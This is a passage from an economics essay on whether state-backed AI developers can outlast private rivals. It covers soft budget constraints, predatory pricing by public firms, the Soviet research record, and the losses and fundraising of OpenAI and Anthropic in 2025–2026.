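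Cheap models could frighten a rival's investors even if nobody intended it. In its November 2025 commentary, Chatham House noted that Anthropic charged $15 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Kimi K2 Thinking cost $2.50. It warned that if American models struggled against such competition, the huge investments behind them might start to look risky. A low price does not prove predatory pricing, however, and Chatham House attributed much of the difference to lower costs.

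Even successful predation may drive out a company but leave its equipment behind. Sappington and Sidak's *Are Public Enterprises the Only Credible Predators?* cites an argument that if an American telephone company bankrupted a long-distance carrier, the carrier's fibre-optic cables would still be there for another company to buy. The same seems true of data centres. A new private developer could buy them cheaply after a crash and start with lower costs than its predecessor.

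### Public firms that do not have to win the money back

A private firm that sells below cost hopes to recover its losses later by charging more. Its rivals can work this out and may wait for it to stop. A state-owned firm is under less pressure to recover its losses. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, taxpayers cannot withdraw their money from a government firm that performs badly, and the firm owes them no dividends. The economist John Lott argued in 1990 that public firms might therefore sell below cost continually, even if no competitor ever left the market.

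Sappington and Sidak (2003), in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises*, worked out when this would happen. They assumed that the managers of a public firm care about its size as well as its profit, because people judge managers by the size of what they run and capital markets do little to restrain them. If *w* is the weight on revenue and 1 − *w* the weight on profit, the firm tries to maximise

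*w* × revenue + (1 − *w*) × (revenue − cost) = revenue − (1 − *w*) × cost.

The firm gives full weight to revenue but only partial weight to costs, so it behaves as if someone were subsidising its costs, even if it receives no subsidy.

Suppose each unit costs $10 to make and demand has a constant price elasticity of 3, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 3%. A profit-maximizing firm charges $15. A public firm that gives revenue and profit equal weight (*w* = 1/2) treats the cost as $5 and charges $7.50. If its competitor's price does not change, it sells eight times as many units as it would at $15 and loses $2.50 on each. Sappington and Sidak find that with demand of this kind, the public firm prices below marginal cost whenever the elasticity is greater than 1/*w*, which here is 2.

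This makes the public firm's threat to sell at $7.50 forever believable, because it wants to sell at that price anyway. A private firm would hurt itself by carrying out the same threat, so competitors could ignore it. The public firm may therefore drive out competitors that are more efficient than it is.

The less such a firm cares about profit, the harder it will also try to raise its competitors' costs, for instance by lobbying for rules that restrict their access to inputs they need. If the law forbids it to sell below marginal cost, it may buy more equipment than it needs to lower that cost. Regulators might find this hard to detect in AI, because every developer has to spend heavily on data centres before it can serve customers.

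These results depend on the public firm's objective. Sappington and Sidak note that a public firm trying to maximise the combined welfare of customers and producers would not generally sell below marginal cost, and one that cared enough about its competitors' profits might charge well above it. *The Effect of Mixed Ownership on Competition* (2024) models partly state-owned firms and finds that they compete less aggressively as the state's share rises. Competitors therefore cannot tell from a government shareholding alone whether to expect a price war.

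The evidence that public firms are more predatory than private ones is suggestive at best. Lott's *Are government or private enterprises more likely to engage in dumping?* (1995) compared how often state-owned and private firms sold goods below cost. According to a review of his later book from the Independent Institute, companies from communist countries attracted more complaints of dumping, or selling exports too cheaply. But complaints don't prove dumping, and competitors may find it easier to accuse a communist state's firms. Lott also examined 85 firms sued for predation and found that they tied managers' pay more closely to short-term profit than other firms did, which he took as a sign that private firms cannot commit to losing money. In their review, Sappington and Sidak object that many of these firms may not have been guilty, and that a predator could have other reasons to reward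 profit. They call his findings on public firms "provocative but not definitive".

### What the argument assumes

State-backed developers can outlast private ones only if governments keep paying, the money buys capability, and private investors really do stop.

Guriev observes that in a model without an end date, an inefficient state-owned firm can survive until the state goes bankrupt. Actual support is often much shorter. CSIS reports that 34% of the Chinese industries receiving subsidies had support for one year, while 24.5% had it for more than a decade. Investors do not know in advance how long support will last, and this uncertainty raises the cost of capital. CSIS adds that Chinese industrial policy often supports a whole sector instead of a particular firm, and that 80% of the competition for support takes place at the local level. A government might therefore keep its AI industry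 alive while letting individual developers close, in which case those developers' budget constraints would be only slightly soft, if soft at all.

A developer can turn money into capability only if it can get the chips, electricity and researchers it needs. American export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, so a yuan spent there may buy a smaller chance of a breakthrough than the same amount spent in the United States. In the invented race, the government no longer has a reason to pay once 20 a year buys less than an 8% chance. A soft budget constraint could keep the developer open below that point, but with little chance of winning.

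Private investors would also have to cut back a great deal. The CICC analysts estimate that China's public and private spending on AI in recent years totaled $165 billion, compared with $563 billion by American companies and government. On those figures, American spending could fall by two-thirds and still exceed China's.

The first sharp fall in AI shares came in China. AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) reports that the Star50 index, which tracks leading Chinese AI and chip companies, lost 40%, or about $480 billion, in less than four months. In November, Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that Chinese technology companies were struggling to find the money to keep up, while the American developer Anthropic had raised more than $80 billion by selling shares to the public. Chatham House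 had imagined a scenario in which the two countries' positions were reversed.

The crash does not refute the view, because the state may replace the investors who have left. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026) thought the crash need not harm China's broader AI ambitions. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a partial precedent. When private investors withdrew from Chinese venture capital funds, state-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions in 2024. But fundraising that year was at its lowest in almost a decade, so the state did not replace all the private money that had left.

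## The case that guaranteed rescue makes firms weaker

A government that keeps an AI developer in business may be preserving a weak competitor. Kornai argued that managers who expect a rescue make less effort, control costs less strictly, respond less to prices, and pay more attention to potential rescuers than to customers. If AI companies behave the same way, a state-backed developer could outlast its private rivals without ever matching their models.

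### What managers do when they expect a rescue

Suppose a firm could reorganise its work to use less electricity, saving $10 million a year. The change would cost no money, but the managers would dislike the disruption and the quarrels with staff as much as losing $6 million of the firm's money. Under a hard budget constraint, they go ahead because the firm keeps the full $10 million. If a ministry covers half of the firm's losses, it cuts its subsidy by half of any saving. The firm then keeps only $5 million, so the managers leave things as they are. The price of electricity would have to rise by more than 20% before they acted, and if the ministry covered the entire loss, no price rise would lead them to act.

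Maskin and Xu describe a similar model by Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, in which managers restructure a failing firm only if it would otherwise go bankrupt. Slackness can also spread from firm to firm. In a model by Enrico Perotti, a government tightens bank credit to force firms to adjust, but many keep selling on credit to customers who can't pay. Once enough firms are insolvent, managers expect the government to rescue them all together, and even those who could have reformed their firms wait.

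Managers also adapt to what their supporters reward. Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, report that the typical manager of a socialist firm was a production engineer whose pay and career depended much more on fulfilling the plan, on the firm's performance and on political loyalty than on profit.

This can happen in a market economy too. Bertero and Rondi (1997), in *Does debt discipline state-owned firms?*, describe a 1977 Italian law that required state-owned firms to estimate what they lost by pursuing goals other than profit, such as bringing industry to poor regions. The treasury then reimbursed them, so a manager could raise the firm's income by submitting a larger estimate. Bertero and Rondi say the procedure was open to abuse.

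### Choosing research projects without being able to stop them

For a company in a capability race, choosing the wrong research would do more damage than wasting electricity, since a firm can waste electricity and still make good products. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that a funder who cannot stop bad projects midway will also reject good ones at the start. Their model applies the refinancing problem to research, where at first not even the researchers who propose projects know which are good.

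Suppose the research stage of a project costs $1 million and development costs another $10 million. A good project then earns $40 million, while a bad one needs a further $35 million before it earns the same amount. The researchers learn which kind they have after the research stage, but the funder finds out only after the development money is spent. The funder then pays the extra $35 million because it will get $40 million in return, even though the project as a whole loses $6 million. Researchers who foresee this keep quiet and carry on. If they knew the last payment would never come, they would abandon a bad project after the research stage, and the funder would lose $1 million instead of $6 million.

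Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 20 of them good. If it can stop bad projects, it can afford to try all 100, and it gets 20 successes and loses 80 first instalments. If it can't stop them, trying everything would mean paying to finish the bad projects too, so it asks experts and committees to choose in advance. If they wrongly reject 40% of the good proposals, it gets 12 successes. The table is based on the generous assumption that the experts work for free and catch every bad proposal.

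| Millions of dollars | Good projects funded | Net gain if the research stage costs 1 | Net gain if the research stage costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all 100 and finish them all | 20 | 100 | −300 |
| Fund all 100 and stop the bad ones | 20 | 500 | 100 |
| Screen, wrongly rejecting 5% of good proposals | 19 | 551 | 475 |
| Screen, wrongly rejecting 40% | 12 | 348 | 300 |
| Screen, wrongly rejecting 70% | 6 | 174 | 150 |

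If experts reject 40% of good proposals, funding every proposal instead of screening produces eight more successes but requires 88 more research stages, or 11 per extra success. Each success earns $30 million after development costs, so funding everything is better when a research stage costs $1 million, and screening is better above about $2.7 million. A funder that can stop projects can also screen them, so it never does worse than one that can't. At $1 million per stage, its advantage is $152 million when experts reject 40% of good proposals and $326 million when they reject 70%. The advantage disappears if a stage costs $5 million or if the experts are nearly always right, because both funders then screen.

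In Qian and Xu's general result, the loss from soft budget constraints likewise grows as prior knowledge gets worse and the research stage gets cheaper, so it should be largest where the science is newest. The screening also takes time, which would matter in a race.

They also predict that a centralised economy may try fewer approaches in parallel, particularly when the outcome is very uncertain and starting is cheap. That could make success less likely. If each approach independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89% with ten approaches but only 49% with three. In an earlier paper, *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies*, Qian and Xu (1992) called the two halves of the problem "too-early-to know" and "too-late-to stop".

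### What happened to Soviet research

Qian and Xu use the theory to explain why centralised economies did badly in computing but not in the nuclear and aerospace industries. As Maskin and Xu put it, the physics behind aerospace was well understood from the start, so committees could judge proposals fairly well. The relevant science was still new when Soviet engineers began developing computers, so screening proposals in advance was much less reliable.

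These are only a few industries, and they differed in other ways. Nuclear weapons and rockets had the attention of the country's leaders, which may have mattered as much as how well scientists understood the physics. In a chapter of *Guns and Rubles*, Harrison describes the Soviet defence industry as invariably close to the global forefront. A soft budget constraint evidently did not prevent good engineering where the state cared enough about the result.

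Kornai later counted 87 revolutionary innovations made during the lifetime of the Soviet Union, 86 of them in capitalist economies. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) starts from this count. The difference is too large to dismiss, but soft budget constraints are only one possible cause. Kornai also pointed out that socialist inventors received insignificant rewards and faced very little competition. A modern state-backed AI company can pay its researchers well and compete for customers, so the Soviet record probably exaggerates its handicap.

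Soviet work on steam-powered aircraft shows how refinancing worked in practice. In the 1930s, as piston engines approached their limits, several Soviet teams tried to replace them with steam turbines. Harrison (2003) reconstructed the story from the archives in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*. Once a project had begun, officials normally renewed its funding without recording a decision. Designers had an incentive to understate the cost and exaggerate the likely results to get the first instalment. If the results fell short, they could blame the funder, who had always paid less than they requested.

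At a review in August 1936, Kaganovich, a senior official, told the designers that he could not sit for three years without seeing results. He offered one designer an aircraft to smash to pieces if the designer could first get it 100 metres off the ground with a turbine. But he would not give up while there was any chance of success, and the projects continued for another two or three years.

Nobody could easily tell whether a project was hopeless or merely badly run, so rival institutes could make a case for taking it over. In December 1937 Sinev, the acting director of one design bureau, listed six steam-turbine projects in three cities, criticised their amateurish scale and proposed combining them in Moscow. A new manager could write off the money already spent and promise to do better with the next instalment. Designers protected themselves by hoarding knowledge. For a year, one engineer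 could not help with a colleague's project because nobody would give him a pass to the site.

Much of this supports Qian and Xu, including the officials' dislike of parallel work. But Qian and Xu's theory also predicts strict screening at the start, whereas Harrison found that projects kept multiplying as inventors sent in proposals. Officials issued far more decisions to merge or cancel rival projects than to authorise new ones. They did close every steam aviation project by the end of 1939, after spending tens of millions of rubles. Harrison notes that engineers in other countries were still interested in steam at the time, so persistence alone doesn't prove that the Soviet budget was softer than anyone else's.

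### Investors who do not share what they know

Dewatripont and Maskin explained how small lenders can refuse a second instalment, but some private investors have plenty of money. Huang and Xu (1998), in *Soft Budget Constraint and the Optimal Choices of Research and Development Projects*, explain how rich investors can also commit to stopping, by financing the project jointly and making sure that each knows something the other does not.

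Suppose two investors have put $10 million into a project that has turned out badly. There are two ways to finish it, each costing another $10 million. The right plan would return $12 million and the wrong one $4 million. A single funder with all the information would choose the right plan and gain $2 million on the new money, though the project would still lose $8 million overall.

In Huang and Xu's model, two investors each have half of the information needed to choose between two plans for a project, and each has a reason to misreport it. The facts that would make the first plan better for the project also make the second plan more profitable for the investor who knows them, so neither investor can rely on what the other reports. If they chose at random, they could expect to get back only 8 for the 10 they put in. They therefore close the project, and the prospect of closure deters bad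 proposals.

According to Maskin and Xu, this implies that several investors should finance risky research together, as venture capitalists often do, while a single company can safely finance more predictable work alone. Guo and colleagues apply the theory to large private companies, which they say have the same trouble stopping their own projects as a socialist state does. In their study of drug companies, those that formed more research alliances with independent firms invented more new molecular entities, which are approved drugs of a new chemical kind. This association fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because companies with promising research may attract more partners, and partners may contribute ideas as well as discipline.

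A government could try to imitate joint financing by having several agencies invest in the same developer. Guo and colleagues argue that under socialism all state-owned firms are in effect divisions of one firm, because the same government controls them. A minister could then settle disputes that would make private investors close a project. Local governments with their own budgets may be different. Maskin and Xu report an argument that Chinese local governments had too little money to rescue loss-making firms, which hardened the firms' budget constraints. But in the studies that Djankov and Murrell reviewed, decentralisation seems to have reduced rescues in China and Mongolia and increased them in Russia. Several state shareholders therefore may or may not give an AI developer a harder budget constraint than a single ministry would.

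### Evidence from firms

Economists have tested Kornai's broader claims about effort and cost control mainly on firms in countries leaving socialism. David Li and Minsong Liang studied 681 Chinese state-owned enterprises between 1980 and 1994. According to Djankov and Murrell, Li and Liang calculated that these firms could have avoided 38% of their losses by employing no "non-production" workers, such as cleaners and political counsellors. Bonuses above the government's limits accounted for another 39%. Without inefficient investments, the average firm's profit margin would have risen from −8.7% to 2.3%.

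Li and Liang also found that firms losing money did not cut back on any of these things, as one would expect if their managers were counting on a rescue. However, the figure for surplus labour is probably too high, because it assumes that cleaners and other non-production workers contribute nothing to output. Firms may also have kept workers because officials would not let them dismiss anyone, rather than because managers expected a rescue.

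Djankov and Murrell combined 31 statistical analyses from 11 studies of formerly socialist countries. Firms with harder budget constraints did better on sales growth or productivity, and the combined result was very unlikely to be due to chance. But the relationship was weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together after allowing for other influences, averaged about 0.03 in Eastern Europe. It averaged between 0.045 and 0.065 in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Even at 0.065, differences in budget constraints account for less than half of 1% of the variation in firms' performance that remains after allowing for those other influences.

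Some individual studies found large effects. One estimated that soft budgets cost Bulgarian firms 3 percentage points of growth a year between 1992 and 1995, and another that they cost Russian firms 5.7% of growth in labour productivity. Soft budgets could have had large effects and still explain little of the variation between firms, because a firm's fortunes in the 1990s depended on many other things, from the collapse of its export markets to the quality of its machines. Poor measurement would also make the relationship look weaker than it was.

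The measures were certainly poor. A soft budget constraint depends on what managers expect, and few researchers asked them. The best attempt was a survey of 249 privatised enterprises in Mongolia, whose managers estimated how much of a sudden fall in revenue the government would make up if jobs were at risk. About 73% expected nothing, 14% expected at least half and 2% expected the full amount. Most other researchers relied on the subsidies, loans or tax relief that firms had received. These measures can mislead in both directions, because a profitable firm may receive a subsidy to compensate for price controls, while a firm that has never needed help may be confident of getting it.

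The main channel of support also differed between countries. Schaffer, who had already criticised the use of overdue trade credit as evidence of soft budgets, showed that bank loans were not a major source of them in Hungary in the early 1990s. In Poland, loss-making firms mostly put off paying taxes and social security contributions. In Russia, local governments exempted such firms from tax. Many Romanian firms did get their support through bank loans, so a researcher who counted only loans would have found soft budgets in Romania but missed those in Poland.

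Djankov and Murrell credit Schaffer with pointing out a more serious problem, which is that poor performance may cause the rescue. Suppose ten firms lose their main export market, their productivity falls by 20%, and the government lends them money. The firms with state loans would then be 20% less productive than other firms, even if the loans had no effect on how anyone worked. Researchers have tried various corrections, none of which Djankov and Murrell consider entirely satisfactory. When they gave more weight to the studies that handled the problem better, the overall test statistic fell from 8.4 to 6.8, still far above the conventional significance threshold of about 2. For the former Soviet republics it fell from 4.2 to 2.3, only slightly above that threshold.

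Reverse causation also weakens the evidence from India. *Slack in the State-Owned Enterprise* (Majumdar 1998) compared 67 state-owned, 63 private and 27 foreign-owned Indian firms in 1991 using data envelopment analysis, which measures how far each firm falls short of the best performers with similar inputs. Firms with more debt, most of it from government-owned lenders, were markedly less efficient. But data for a single year could not show whether easy credit had made firms wasteful or wasteful firms had needed more credit.

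A second study, *Assessing Comparative Efficiency of the State-Owned Mixed and Private Sectors* (Majumdar 1998), covers Indian industry from 1973–74 to 1988–89. It found that state-owned enterprises were less efficient than mixed-ownership ones, which were less efficient than private ones. Earlier researchers had found no difference. The longer period makes this ranking more convincing, but the study compares firms by type of owner, which is not the same as comparing them by how soft their budget constraints are.

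### What changed in Italy

Italy offers a better test because the government's willingness to pay changed while many firms still belonged to the state. Bertero and Rondi describe how state holding companies, set up in the 1930s to rescue failing banks and manufacturers, grew to control large parts of Italian industry. Until the 1960s these firms were largely profitable, and observers abroad treated them as a model. In the 1970s politicians interfered more. They chose factory sites, appointed top managers and had the holding companies buy failing private firms. A 1979 survey put state-owned firms' debt at about 13 times their equity, compared with 3.5 times for private firms. None of the state-owned firms risked bankruptcy, because the government supplied new capital and banks, mostly state-owned, supplied new loans.

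The government eventually could not afford this. Its deficit had risen from 3.7% of national income in 1970 to 11.3% in 1982, and membership of the European Monetary System from 1979 put pressure on it to control spending. Bertero and Rondi argue that budget constraints had hardened by the end of the 1980s. They followed 1,318 state-owned and private manufacturers from 1977 to 1993 and estimated separately how firms responded to heavy debt in the soft and hard periods. Under the hard constraint, state-owned firms in financial difficulty raised their productivity and cut jobs.

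A later paper, *Does a switch of budget regimes affect investment and managerial discretion* (Bertero and Rondi, 2002), found a similar change in investment. After the budget constraint hardened, managers had less freedom to overinvest or to collude with politicians who wanted votes. European integration and the prospect of privatisation were also changing Italian industry at the time, so the hardening may not explain all of the change. Still, these results suggest that state-owned firms can behave much like private ones when their managers stop expecting a rescue.

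Djankov and Murrell's wider findings also suggest that state ownership is only part of the problem. Partly privatised companies in which the state kept a stake restructured more than companies owned by their own managers and workers. Competition also helped. In a typical study, firms in highly competitive industries were 20–30% more productive than monopolies. An AI company that has a state fund among several shareholders and must win customers from strong rivals may therefore suffer little from its state backing, unless it also expects a rescue.

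### Cutting costs and finding something new

Most of these studies measure how quickly old factories cut waste, and success at that may not carry over to advancing the state of the art. In *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring*, Coricelli and Djankov studied more than 4,000 Romanian enterprises between 1992 and 1995 and found that hardened budget constraints led firms to reduce their workforces. But in their model, firms do not restructure actively, for example by developing new products, unless they can also raise money from outside. Djankov and Murrell cite a similar result from the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, where harder budgets made firms more cost-efficient but did not help them increase their revenue.

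An AI developer does not start with decades of surplus labour, and it needs a great deal of money before it can build anything new. If its investors become cautious, a private developer may save money by dropping the research it needs for its next model, so the evidence from Romania gives some support to the other side. The theories of Qian and Xu and of Huang and Xu address research directly, but there is much less evidence for them than there is on costs.

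### How far the argument applies to AI

In Qian and Xu's theory, the handicap depends on how well people can judge a project in advance and how much it costs to try. Training a larger version of a familiar kind of model resembles Soviet aerospace, because engineers can predict the result fairly well and full-sized attempts are too expensive for anyone to start many and stop most of them. Private developers must also choose in advance, so they gain little from being able to stop. Testing a new training method on a small model is more like early computing, because it is cheap and experts are bad at predicting what will work. A state-backed developer should therefore be at less of a disadvantage when progress comes mainly from scaling up known methods, and fall further behind when progress depends on new ideas.

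This argument assumes that the government funds individual research projects. If it funds a developer as a whole and lets the managers choose the experiments, they may still be able to stop the bad ones. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Erik Berglöf and Roland in which a bank with good alternatives refuses to refinance poor projects. Suppose another $10 million of computing time would let a disappointing experiment return $12 million, while a new experiment using the same computing time would return $15 million on average. A research director with limited computing time would stop the old experiment, even if a ministry would cover the company's losses at the end of the year. The director would have less reason to stop it if the ministry supplied extra computing time whenever a project ran short.

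A developer that cannot buy additional advanced chips at any price has to use the ones it has carefully, however soft its budget constraint. American export controls may have had this effect in China, and could help explain the small, cheap models that Chatham House described. Companies with hard budget constraints would be expected to build such models too, so the models are poor evidence that state backing does no harm.

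In the hypothetical race from the last section, a private developer had a 10% chance of a breakthrough each year, at a cost of $20 billion. Suppose a state-backed rival spends the same but has only a 6% chance each year because it chooses its research less well. If private investors stop after three years and the state-backed developer continues until it succeeds, it has about a 75% chance of making the breakthrough first. If it chose its research equally well, its chance would be 77%. The difference is small because the state-backed developer can keep trying for as long as it needs after its competitor has quit.

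The handicap adds a lot to the cost. With a 6% chance of a breakthrough each year, the developer would need almost 17 years on average and would spend about $333 billion to achieve one worth $250 billion to its government. Only a government that would lose a lot by closing the developer would keep paying. If the private investors held out for ten years instead of three, the handicap would reduce the state-backed developer's chance of winning from 56% to 49%. These figures also assume that no new private competitor enters the race, which becomes less likely the longer the developer takes.

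## The case that private AI investors tolerate losses as readily as states

Private investors have already covered larger losses at individual AI developers than any government is known to have covered. The cases for and against state backing both depend on private investors giving up before governments do. If private investors are as willing as governments to keep funding losses, state backing gives a developer little extra endurance to offset the waste it may cause.

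### How much private money AI developers have lost

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the largest losses. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from the company's audited accounts that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, more than half of it on research and development. This left an operating loss of $20.9 billion, up from $8.8 billion in 2024. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company then raised $122 billion from investors in a round that closed in early 2026, the largest private fundraising on record.

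The losses grew in 2026. OpenAI told investors that it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The *Financial Times* put the loss at about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites that figure and a report by The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash over the year, about 80% more than it had forecast. That $45 billion is more than a quarter of the $165 billion that CICC analysts estimate for all Chinese spending on AI in recent years. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if its revenue triples to $105 billion as it forecasts.

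Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised even more in 2026 but lost far less on its operations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's amended filing for its share offering, which shows an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs more than long-term contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

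In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds at $81 billion, of which about $2 billion went to selling shareholders. Strategic partners bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic was close to breaking even on its operations, so the offering is better evidence of investors' optimism than of their tolerance for losses. OpenAI is a harder test of that tolerance.

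### Losses that cost no cash

Headlines often gave much larger losses for both companies. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

Much of the adjustment comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When investors value the company more highly, the notes also become more valuable, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has paid nothing out. If a company borrows $10 billion this way and its shares then triple in value, the notes are worth about $30 billion and the company records a $20 billion loss.

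| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 60.4 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 104.0 |

OpenAI's $60.4 billion net loss for 2025 includes $41.6 billion from similar changes in value. Some reports give the loss as $38.5 billion because the accounts assign part of it to other owners.

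Operating losses do not exactly match cash burn either. A company may pay staff in shares, which uses no cash, or buy equipment and spread the cost over several years in its operating results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, when it reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Cash burn is the best of these measures for judging how long a company can last, since it has to close when it can't pay its bills.

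### Why private funders may keep paying

Existing shareholders, unlike new investors, may put in more money to avoid reporting losses on shares they already own. Suppose a fund values its OpenAI shares at $10 billion, based on a company valuation of $1.25 trillion, but new investors will pay only $1 trillion. If OpenAI sells shares at the lower valuation, the fund has to report a $2 billion loss. If the fund instead buys $1 billion of new shares at the higher valuation, it overpays by $200 million but can postpone the larger write-down. A manager whose pay depends on reported values may prefer to overpay, much as Japanese banks rolled over bad loans to avoid admitting losses. It is hard to know how common this is. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a financial adviser who told the *Financial Times* that there had been "lots of arm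 twisting" with existing investors.

Suppliers gain from a developer's spending even when the developer loses money. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power and also a shareholder, came to $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent serving its customers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on cloud computing from Google, which also owns shares in Anthropic. The chipmaker Nvidia took part in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round.

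An invented example shows why such a supplier may be patient. A chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker has given up only $4 billion in cash, so it gains if its new shares are worth more than that. But if another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, the shares must be worth at least $10 billion to match that sale. Investing in customers is most attractive when a supplier has few other buyers, so such investment could increase at the start of a slump. It could not continue for long if the supplier's sales collapsed.

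A supplier could also rescue a developer without any government, by letting it postpone its bills.

Some developers belong to companies with other, profitable businesses. Google and Meta, for example, can pay for their AI models from advertising. These parents don't need to persuade outside investors every year, as long as their free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, stays positive. But AI spending has been using up that cash. Amazon, which builds its own models and supplies computing power to Anthropic, reported free cash flow of $11.2 billion for 2025, down from $38.2 billion in 2024. Its operations brought in more cash than the year before, but its capital expenditure rose by about $50 billion. Once free cash flow falls below zero, a parent has to draw on its reserves, borrow or sell shares, so it has to care more about what outsiders think.

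Shareholders may also be unable to stop a developer that already has their money. They can sell their shares, but that doesn't take money out of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a requirement that the company balance profit against a public purpose.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. The November share sales raised this to roughly $250 billion. The company has to spend $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the next 12 months, and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It could therefore probably operate for several years without another investor. Ortutay nevertheless expects it to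 run through its cash quickly unless it raises more, because it has signed commitments of about $900 billion over as much as two decades. Anthropic would need much higher revenue or new capital to meet them all.

### What a bubble can pay for

Shareholders can also fund losses because they are too optimistic. According to the July 2026 commentary that Caixin Global summarised, this optimism makes up for private underinvestment in AI in the United States. The commentary says that AI-related capital expenditure accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026. The equity risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, had fallen to zero.

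Whether a bubble corrects underinvestment depends on its size. Suppose data centres cost $100 million each and benefit other people half as much as they benefit their investors. A data centre is worth building if it earns its investors more than $67 million, because the total benefit then exceeds $100 million. Investors who forecast accurately build only those that will earn more than $100 million. If investors overestimate their earnings by half, they build every one that will earn more than $67 million, which is the right amount for society, although some of the investors lose money. If they overestimate threefold, they build every one that will earn more than $33 million, and much of that investment is wasted.

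A crash can then make investors too pessimistic. If they underestimate earnings by a fifth, they build only data centres that will earn more than $125 million, so investment is lower than if nobody had ever been too optimistic. The commentary compares this with the dot-com crash. It also accepts that government investment in China would produce inefficient and redundant projects, but presents this as better than falling behind. On this view, both countries waste some money to develop AI, but American shareholders can stop funding it at any time.

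### Whether private developers expect a public rescue

Private investors might tolerate losses for longer if they thought the government would eventually share them. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could help finance the company's data centres. After an outcry she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one.

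A federal loan guarantee lowers a developer's interest costs. Suppose lenders want an average return of 4% and think there is a 10% chance that a developer will default within a year, and that they would then recover 40% of the loan. Without a guarantee, they would have to charge about 11% interest. With a full guarantee they would charge 4%, which on a $10 billion loan would save the developer about $710 million a year if it stayed solvent. The government would pay nothing in most years, but its average cost would be $640 million a year.

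Lenders can reduce their rates without a formal guarantee. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the government would repay them in full after a default, they would charge about 7.4%. Interest rates are therefore some evidence of whether lenders expect a rescue. Dina cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI finds borrowing expensive because the main agencies have not rated its credit, and Ortutay reports that lenders worry about AI companies' debts. Lenders evidently do not regard a federal rescue as certain, though they may still think it possible.

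David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Friar that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major developers, and if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But in an interview released that week, he had said he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later said he had not been talking about financing data centres.

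OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. A tax credit open to every company, or a guarantee with an agreed price, is a subsidy but does not by itself create a soft budget constraint. Friar's remark shows that OpenAI's managers had considered federal help, but not that they were counting on it.

Sacks's promise is more believable than a bare refusal to pay because he explained why one developer's closure would do little harm. If OpenAI alone failed, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google, but that reasoning would not apply if several developers failed together. If AI spending really accounts for nearly half of economic growth, a general collapse could cause a recession, and a government might rescue the industry to prevent one. This gives developers a perverse incentive to take the same risks as their rivals, since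 a rescue is more likely if they all fail at once.

Government ownership could make rescue more likely. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes proposals from June 2026. White House officials had discussed with Altman a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government, which would use them to give Americans part of AI companies' profits. According to CNBC, these talks had been going on for more than a year, so they began before the backstop dispute. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics.

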